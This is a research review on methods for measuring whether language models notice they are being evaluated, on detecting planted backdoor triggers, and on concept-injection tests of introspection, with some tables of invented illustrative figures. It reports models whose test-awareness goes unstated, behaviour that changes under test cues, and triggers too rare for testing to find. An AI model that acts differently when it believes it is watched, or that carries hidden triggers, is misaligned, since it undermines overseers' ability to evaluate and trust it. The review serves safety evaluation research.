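Similar questions can also measure different things. GPT-5.4 judged transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work, SWE-bench Mini and GDPval. When asked where a transcript came from, it gave "evaluation" an average score above 0.89. When it was asked whether the motivation was to accomplish a practical task or to measure performance, the score was at most 0.05. Both answers are defensible for a benchmark built from practical tasks, so the low score is weak evidence that the model failed to recognise a test.

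Other methods don't ask about testing at all:

| Method | Hits | False alarms | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether it is a test | Many | Many | The question suggests the answer |
| Ask what the user wants | Fewer | Fewer | Someone must grade an open answer |
| Search the model's reasoning for mentions of a test | Few, with a strict grader | Usually few | Silence is weak evidence |
| Train a probe on internal activations | Depends on the cut-off | Depends on the cut-off | The probe may track format or wording |

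The grader can affect results as much as the method does. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether six open models mentioned being tested while they answered questions from an honesty benchmark. On a scale from 0 to 3, at least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0. But when the judge rescored responses from the same experiment on a scale from 0 to 100, the share above zero for the post-trained Olmo 3 models rose from about 3–6% to 57–67%. The 0-to-3 instructions told the judge to choose the lower category when in doubt, so the judge's criterion probably explains part of the gap. All these responses were to test questions, so the data give no false-alarm rate for either scale.

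### Awareness that the model doesn't state

Heidari and colleagues also trained linear probes to separate tests from real use. In all six models, the probe at the best layer had an AUC above 0.7. The probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19, and for most of the models a random direction in the activations predicted this about as well. The activations therefore contained information about whether a prompt was a test, but the probe did not isolate whatever leads a model to mention one.

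Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always state it. Anthropic found significantly more stated awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card, reports that in behavioural audits of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, 6.5% of turns showed awareness only in the internal activations, 0.8% only in the text and 0.3% in both. Another 9.4% were ambiguous.

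The text therefore revealed awareness in only 0.3 of the 6.8 percentage points where the internal measure clearly found it, or about 4%. The internal measure also clearly found awareness in only 0.3 of the 1.1 points where the model stated it, or about 27%. Neither measure can be treated as the correct answer when checking the other.

Probes also depend on the wording that researchers use to train them. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) found that, in every model family it measured, changing the wording could reverse the sign of the correlation between awareness and model size. Averaging over several wordings helps, but adding more test items to a single wording does not.

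### Whether test cues change behaviour

Nayan and colleagues added short statements to 200 harmful requests and measured how often 35 models complied. These are the averages:

| Added statement | Compliance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | |
| This is a real situation | 12.2% | −5.8 points |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% | −4.8 points |

Models behaved more safely on average when told about a grader, but the opposite cue had a slightly larger effect in the same direction. Perhaps both statements make the request seem more serious. The average effect of the grader statement is therefore poor evidence of a response to testing in particular, though the researchers could have interpreted it that way if they hadn't also tried the opposite cue. The drops are unlikely to be random variation, because running identical harmless prompts twice changed the results by at most 0.8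 points.

Other evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes behaviour is mixed, as Heidari and colleagues explain in a review. Knecht and colleagues found that stated awareness had little causal effect on open reasoning models' benchmark results. Aranguri and Bloom found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often on a safety benchmark, and Schoen and colleagues found that reasoning about being evaluated made models less likely to take covert actions. These studies used different models and tasks, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

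Nayan and colleagues also compared six measures of awareness and its effects. Only one of the 15 correlations was statistically significant. Models that were better at recognising tests were less affected by the framing of harmful requests (a correlation of −0.79). Ordinary detection was not significantly correlated with detection when format was controlled, or with the probe results. The researchers conclude that evaluation awareness is not one ability, but noisy measures could also explain the weak correlations, especially with so many models close to chance. The large drop in AUC when format was controlled is better evidence for their conclusion, since it shows directly that two apparent tests of the same ability can give different results.

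### A response curve for test cues

Most of these experiments compare prompts with and without a cue. A response curve would also show how strong the cue must be to change the response. In one possible design, an AI agent makes a mistake while preparing a refund report, and the measured response is whether it tells the customer.

1. Choose four details of the task that can each look test-like or ordinary. For example, the customer's address can end in "example.com" or in a normal domain, and the refund can be exactly $1,000.00 or $1,013.42.
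2. Set the level to the number of test-like details, from 0 to 4, and choose at random which details they are. The task and the length of the prompt then stay nearly the same, and no single detail marks the top level.
3. Use level 0 as the catch trial, which gives the false-alarm rate for detection and the baseline for behaviour.
4. Add a control series with equally noticeable changes that don't suggest a test, such as an unusual foreign domain.
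5. Measure detection and behaviour in separate conversations, because asking about tests is itself a test cue.
6. Fit a separate curve to each response, and resample whole tasks for the intervals.

The results might look like these invented figures:

| Test-like details | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "test" when asked | 16% | 40% | 69% | 89% | 98% |
| Mentions a test unprompted | 0% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
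| Reports its mistake | 30% | 32% | 37% | 46% | 58% |

Between levels 0 and 4, d' is about 3.0 for the direct question and 0.7 for the behaviour, so the cues affect what the model does much less than how it answers when asked. An evaluation with all four details would record honest reports in 58% of trials, compared with 30% without them. Evaluators may not need to remove every detail, since removing three of the four would bring the rate down to 32%.

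The change in reporting rate from level 0 is more informative than a 50% threshold, which would be a poor summary of the behaviour. A model that reports its mistakes 45% of the time without any cue would have a lower threshold than this one even if the cues affected it less. If the control series also raised the rate to 58%, the effect would not be specific to testing.

Researchers have already used parts of this design. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) used cues of graded strength that point a model towards a wrong answer, changing only one sentence between strengths. It also found that preprocessing had left the cued and uncued prompts identical in 24% of the rows for one type of cue. Comparing the final prompts before a run would catch this error. Heidari and colleagues report that another 2026 benchmark, by a different Li and colleagues, lets researchers switch individual test cues on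 and off.

*Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) comes close to measuring a behavioural response to graded test cues. It gave AI agents no cue, a general statement that they were being evaluated, or a more specific one. In the agents that carried out the tasks, the general cue raised the rate of legitimate actions by only 0.35 percentage points on average, though the effects varied between models. In a second part of the experiment, agents wrote notes for other agents, and their specific cue said that the evaluation concerned whether the notes preserved limits on authorisation. That cue also tells the agent which behaviour is wanted, so it is not simply a stronger version of the general cue.

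Searches up to December 2026 found no study that varied realistic test cues over several levels and fitted separate curves for detection and behaviour on the same tasks, so this design remains a proposal.

### Planted triggers

Planted triggers are easier to study in that researchers know what the trigger is and when it is present. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) examined models that continue an English text in French or German after a fixed three-word phrase. They split the models' activations into separate features, looked for those that were active when the phrase was present, and then switched them off or amplified them.

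The features that detected a trigger often differed from those that controlled the behaviour. At one layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best features for the French and German triggers detected them equally well. Amplifying features for the French trigger made up to 95% of ordinary prompts continue in French, but amplifying those for the German trigger made only 7% continue in German. Antoun and colleagues suggest that this is because the models saw little German in training. A feature that reliably indicates a trigger may therefore be useful for monitoring but not for changing the behaviour.

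A model can also state that a trigger is present without acting on it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied agents that announced a trigger and then took an unwanted action. Further training could almost eliminate the action while the agents still announced the trigger every time.

### Why a staircase cannot find an unknown trigger

Prompts close to a trigger may not set it off at all. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter and obsessions with other series do not meet this condition. In their tests, the model quoted Voldemort on every prompt that met the condition and on none of the others.

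This sharp boundary comes partly from training, because the researchers included near-misses with normal answers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) did the same, using classical music as the trigger and other kinds of music as near-misses. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes trigger-like behaviour that models learn by accident. Such behaviour might have a more gradual boundary, because nobody has trained the model on near-misses.

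A staircase needs changes in the response rate to guide it toward a trigger. Suppose the trigger is an exact three-word phrase, and prompts with none, one or two of the words produce the behaviour 0% of the time. A prompt with two correct words then gives the same result as a prompt with none, so the experimenter can't tell which is closer. The information from one trial, β²p(1 − p), is zero wherever the response probability p is zero. The experimenter would also need to know the phrase to build a scale of closeness to it, and could then test the phrase directly.

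Internal activations sometimes give a graded signal near a trigger when behaviour does not. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a clean model to imitate the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then looked for prompts on which the two still differed. Out of 518 groups of prompts, the models differed most on the group about Harry Potter, even though the suspect model did not produce the quotation in response to those prompts. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, so the search was somewhat easier than a real audit. They caution that the method offers little help when the trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, because such a string has no related topics to search.

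Threshold methods characterise dimensions that the experimenter already knows or suspects, but do not search for new ones. Once a search has pointed to Harry Potter as a possible trigger, for instance, an experimenter could write increasingly enthusiastic messages about it and measure where the behaviour begins.

### How many trials a rare trigger needs

Testers can also run many varied prompts and see whether anything unusual happens. If a behaviour occurs with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of never seeing it in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p after n trials without an occurrence:

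(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

| Independent trials | Upper bound if the behaviour never occurs | Chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 95% |

If a model shows a behaviour on one in 10,000 prompts on average, there is more than a one-in-three chance that the behaviour won't appear in 10,000 trials. At a million such prompts a day, the model would show it about 100 times.

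The trials must be independent. If each prompt either contains the trigger or does not, 3,000 prompts sampled ten times each count as only 3,000 trials. The upper bound is then 0.1%, and the chance of seeing a trigger that occurs in one of every 10,000 prompts is only 26%.

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) found no explicit mention of a test in 35,095 pieces of reasoning from deepseek-v4-pro. If the pieces were independent, the upper bound on the rate of mentions would be about one in 11,700. But another model, mimo-v2.5, produced 37 mentions in 44,240 pieces, all in 8 of 273 episodes, so mentions clearly cluster. If deepseek-v4-pro also ran about 273 episodes, a safer upper bound is mentions in about 1.1% of episodes.

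The grader must also recognise the behaviour when it occurs. If it misses half the cases, the testers need twice as many trials to get the same bound.

The bound applies only to prompts from the same source as the test prompts. Testing a model on thirty thousand English questions gives no information about a trigger that appears only in Japanese, and a secret trigger phrase will almost certainly never come up by chance.

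## Measuring whether models detect changes to their internal states

Researchers can also put a signal inside a model instead of in its prompt. In concept injection, they add a pattern associated with a concept, such as bread, to the model's activations and ask whether the model detects anything.

This is a yes/no detection task. The stimulus level is the injection strength, or how much of the pattern the researchers add. Trials with no injection are catch trials, and a "yes" on one is a false alarm. The prompts usually call the added pattern a "thought", but the experiments measure only how the model's answers depend on it.

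### Lindsey's experiment

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded the activations of Claude models as they were about to answer "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern for bread. Lindsey then told the models that a researcher might inject a thought, and asked whether they detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before it mentioned the concept, because a model that has already written "bread" could infer the injection from its own text.

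At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named about 20% of 50 concepts. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 catch trials. Opus 4.1 detected only 9 of 100 random patterns, even at a size equivalent to four times the best strength.

Choosing the best settings after seeing the results makes a detection rate look somewhat too high. *Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that accept images, avoided this by testing the chosen settings on new concepts. Gemma 3 27B detected and named 38% of the 50 concepts used to choose its settings and 33% of 100 new ones.

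### Why one threshold describes many concepts badly

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B on 500 concepts, with 100 injection trials for each. The average detection rate was 38.2% and the median was 30.0%. But the model detected 55 concepts on at least 90% of trials and never detected 63 others. It detected garlic every time and trees 97% of the time, but never silk, mirrors or irony.

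All of these trials used the same strength, which was far above the threshold for garlic and below any threshold for silk. As with other mixtures of items, pooling concepts could produce a gradual curve even if the curve for each concept is steep. If the model can't detect some concepts at any strength, the pooled curve would also level off below 100%, as if the model had a high lapse rate.

The pooled threshold would also depend on the choice of concepts. The ones that Gemma detected best tended to be concrete and vivid, such as thunderstorms and scorpions, whereas Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". The mix of concrete and abstract nouns in the list would therefore affect which model appeared more sensitive. Estimating a threshold for each concept, and reporting how many concepts never reach it, is more informative.

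Studies don't measure strength in a common unit. Macar and colleagues multiplied each concept's pattern by 4, so larger patterns produced larger changes, while Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues scaled every pattern to 20% of the size of the activation they were changing. Differences in size don't explain Gemma's results, since a pattern's size was only weakly correlated with detection (−0.15).

### A general shift towards "yes"

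The central criticism is that an injection may make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B in *Detecting the Disturbance* (2026, first released in December 2025). They injected a concept into the tokens of one sentence and asked the model whether it had detected a thought there. Without an injection, the log-odds of "yes" against "no" were −3.96.

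A strong injection in the first layer raised the log-odds by 3.19. Counting any increase as a detection gave an accuracy of 97.3%, where chance is 50%. But the same injection raised the log-odds by 3.22 for unrelated questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts for the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999. A general shift in the model's answers therefore accounted for all of the apparent detection in this test.

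These invented rates show how control questions expose such a shift, and how they can miss it:

| Share of "yes" answers | No injection | Model R, injected | Model S, injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you detect an injected thought?" | 2% | 40% | 40% |
| An unrelated question that the model finds confusing | 2% | 40% | 3% |
| An unrelated question with an obvious answer | 0.01% | 2.7% | 0.02% |

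On the first question, both models have a d' of 1.80 between injection and catch trials. The confusing question shows that the injection has only made Model R more likely to say "yes". The injection shifts Model R by 1.80 standard deviations on all three questions, but this hardly shows on the obvious question because the rate of "yes" answers is saturated. A good control question therefore needs to get "yes" answers about as often as the detection question does when there is no injection. Otherwise, the experimenter should compare log-odds, as Hahami and colleagues did.

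### Control questions in later studies

Lindsey had already asked unrelated questions and found no increase in "yes" answers, so the criticism may apply more to small models. Several 2026 studies used more controls.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected a concept into the first turn of a conversation with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and stopped the injection before asking about it, so any effect had to come from stored computations for the earlier text. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.8% without an injection to 39.9% with one. Without the document, it rose from 0.2% to 0.3%.

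On questions with obvious answers, the injection shifted the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points, but this is weak evidence against a general shift toward "yes". The injection multiplied the odds of "yes" to the detection question by about 82, and the same increase in odds would raise a 0.001% chance of "yes" to only 0.08%. Confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, are a better test, and on these the probability shifted by up to 25.8 points. The largest shift on the detection question was 39.1 points, but with some prompts the confusing questions showed a larger shift than the detection question did.

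Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used questions closer to the original one. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B and also asked questions such as whether another model had received an injection. At many layers, Qwen said "yes" to that question as often as to the question about itself. At one of the better layers, it still said that it felt as though it had hands in 29% of trials with a strong injection. It detected injections at that layer more often, in an average of 53.9% of trials across all strengths. Some of those detections probably come from a shift towards "yes" on questions of this kind, but the shift doesn't seem to account for all of them.

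Macar and colleagues give another argument against a general shift. If adding a pattern pushes a model towards "yes", subtracting it should push the model towards "no". They took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well and injected the difference between the two patterns in one direction and then the other. In 23.3% of the pairs, Gemma reported an injection both times. This rules out a single direction for "yes" as the whole explanation, but an injection in either direction might still weaken a general tendency to say "no". Control questions are still necessary because the researchers found that injections suppress features that promote "no" answers, and these features are also active before the word "no" in ordinary text.

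### Detecting an injection but naming the wrong concept

Models often report an injection but fail to identify what was injected. Qwen3-235B detected 53.9% of injections at one layer, but it never correctly named more than 13.9% at any layer. Of its 4,733 specific wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual but lacks reliable information about what it is.

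The researchers also made each model say the injected word, such as "Bread", before the question, as if unprompted. This raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and detection by up to 11.4, which suggests that naming and detection depend on partly different processes.

A model can also name the injected concept without detecting the injection, since steering it towards bread makes it more likely to mention bread whatever the question. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues measured this effect by asking models for the first word that came to mind, without mentioning injections. Gemma named the exact concept in 3.3% of these trials, compared with 31.3% when asked about injected thoughts. Qwen3-VL-8B showed the opposite pattern, naming the concept in 8.7% of first-word trials but only 3.3% when asked about injected thoughts. It nevertheless reported 61% of concept injections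 and only 9% of random ones.

### A masked design with a positive control

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, August 2026) gave eight open models ordinary benchmark questions, altered their activations, and asked them whether their computation had changed. The controls were sham runs with no alteration, random perturbations, and a separate copy of the model that saw only the text. The random perturbations were meant to disrupt the output as much as the main alteration did, but this matching succeeded for only one model.

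No model reliably distinguished the alterations from the sham runs. The largest experiment had 11,216 pairs of trials and an AUC of 0.5007, almost exactly chance. To check that the method could detect success, Ferrara trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to report alterations of this kind. The trained copy reported all 100 alterations in a new set and had no false alarms in 100 sham runs, giving a d' of 5.15.

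That value is the highest possible with 100 trials of each kind after the correction for rates of 100% and 0%. The positive control shows that the questions and scoring can identify a model that reliably reports alterations, but it doesn't show how well they would detect a weak ability.

The 11,216 pairs also come from only two models. Ordinary Qwen2.5-7B almost always said "no" and Mistral-7B usually said "yes", whether or not there was an alteration. If a model always gives the same answer, its AUC is 0.5, however much information it has. In a smaller experiment, Qwen2.5-7B said "no" on every trial that Ferrara could score, but its average stated confidence was 0.62 after an alteration and 0.86 after a sham run. These confidence ratings gave an AUC of 0.647, equivalent to a d' of about 0.5. This was the best result among eight models, so it may overstate the effect. It still shows how an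 extreme criterion can hide sensitivity.

Ferrara's results don't contradict the concept injection studies. Ferrara tested models with at most 15 billion parameters, and altered their activations by removing, rescaling or replacing them, or by adding noise, instead of adding the pattern for a concept.

### Why a few clean catch trials are not enough

Lederman and Mahowald observed no false alarms in 30 catch trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama. By the 3/n rule, the actual false-alarm rates could still be as high as about 10% and 6%. If only one conversation in 1,000 contained an injection, a model that detected 54% of injections and had a 10% false-alarm rate would raise nearly 200 false alarms for every injection it detected.

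The uncertainty also affects conclusions about sensitivity. Macar and colleagues removed a direction in Gemma's activations that is associated with refusals. At a lower injection strength than in the main experiment, this raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false-alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. They conclude that the original model has an ability that it normally fails to show. But the modified model has a d' of 1.81, and whether that is an improvement depends on the rate hidden behind the original zero:

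| Original model's true false-alarm rate | Original d' |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 |
| 0.1% | 1.85 |
| 0.01% | 2.48 |

If the true false-alarm rate was 0.1%, the change affected only the criterion. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 independent catch trials without a false alarm.

The catch trials must also vary in the same ways as the injection trials. Macar and colleagues found no false alarms when they numbered the trials from 1 to 10, but the label "Trial 30" reliably made Gemma report a thought about apples. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues recorded 3 false alarms in 972 catch trials with their main prompt, but with a reworded prompt, Gemma reported an injected thought for 93% of pictures of objects without any injection. It named associations with the picture, such as "loyalty" for a dog.

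Without the false-alarm rate, a hit rate can also make a model seem better at detecting injections than it is. Gemma's base model reported about 40% of injections, close to the post-trained model's 38.2%, but its false-alarm rate was 42.3%.

### Injections that damage the answer

Strong injections can make a model produce repetitive or meaningless text. Suppose 100 strong injections lead to 30 reports of an injection, 10 denials and 60 garbled answers. Macar and colleagues counted garbled answers as failures to detect, which would give a detection rate of 30%. Lederman and Mahowald excluded them, which would give 75%. Excluding garbled answers can produce a high rate from very few answers, since Lederman and Mahowald kept settings in which as little as 5% of the output was coherent.

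Ferrara found a similar problem with answers that the scoring program couldn't read. In a set of tests on three models, unreadable answers made up 14.4% of answers after an alteration and 11.1% after a sham run. Excluding them gave a d' of 0.02, while counting them as "no" gave −0.06.

A strong injection can also change what the model reports. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues showed Gemma a blank grey image, it reported none of the injected concepts as visible objects with the weakest injections, 23% at the main strength and 51% at twice that strength. The detection curve may therefore rise and then fall as strength increases. An experimenter should report the share of unusable answers at each strength and check that the model can still answer ordinary questions properly.

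### Asking where instead of whether

Localisation and forced-choice tasks remove the effect of a general shift towards answering "yes". Hahami and colleagues showed Llama-3.1-8B ten sentences, injected a concept into one, and asked which sentence contained it. At the best layer and strength, the model chose correctly 88% of the time, against a chance rate of 10%. They injected concepts into each sentence in turn, so a preference for a particular position or sentence could not produce this score.

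In another task, the researchers injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which injection was stronger. After correcting for the model's preference for one position, they found that it answered correctly up to 83% of the time. Accuracy was lower when the two strengths were closer together, as it is when people compare weights.

The same small model's yes/no answers showed no detection beyond the general shift, but its localisation results are good evidence that injections affect later processing in a way that depends on their position and strength. However, the model could localise only injections in early layers, where adding a pattern is not very different from changing the words of the sentence. The model might also tend to choose the injected sentence whatever the question. Asking it an unrelated question about the same ten sentences would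 test this.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested naming with a forced choice, in which the model picked the injected concept from a shuffled list of nine. With the best prompt, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". Shuffling removes position bias, but steering can still bias the model toward the injected word, so this task also needs a steering-only control.

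### Detecting an anomaly and knowing one's own state

A model could pass all these tests by detecting that something is unusual, without distinguishing a change to its activations from an odd prompt. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that experiments with only injected and normal trials can't separate the two, because the unusual trials are exactly the injected ones. A third kind of trial, in which the prompt pushes the model towards a concept without any injection, makes the explanations predict different answers:

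| Does the model report an injection? | Detects anything unusual | Distinguishes injections |
|---|---|---|
| Normal prompt, no injection | No | No |
| Normal prompt, injection | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt that pushes towards a concept, no injection | Yes | No |

Singh and colleagues tested four open models this way. The models often reported an injection on the third kind of trial, even when the instructions explained the difference. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found something similar when they falsely told the model that they had changed its weights through training. The model detected injections about as well as when they described the change correctly, so its answers did not depend on the kind of change.

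Not every oddity in the text causes a false alarm. When Lederman and Mahowald made the models say an irrelevant word without injecting anything, neither model reported an injection. However, the models can still mistake some effects of a prompt for an injection.

A model that separated all three kinds of trial might still not represent its own state in any richer sense. Singh and colleagues give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Such a rule could detect injections very accurately, with a high d', although it only compares a number with a cut-off. Researchers cannot use response counts to distinguish this rule from more elaborate self-monitoring unless the two would produce different answers on some trial, so they also need to trace how the injection affects the answer inside the model.
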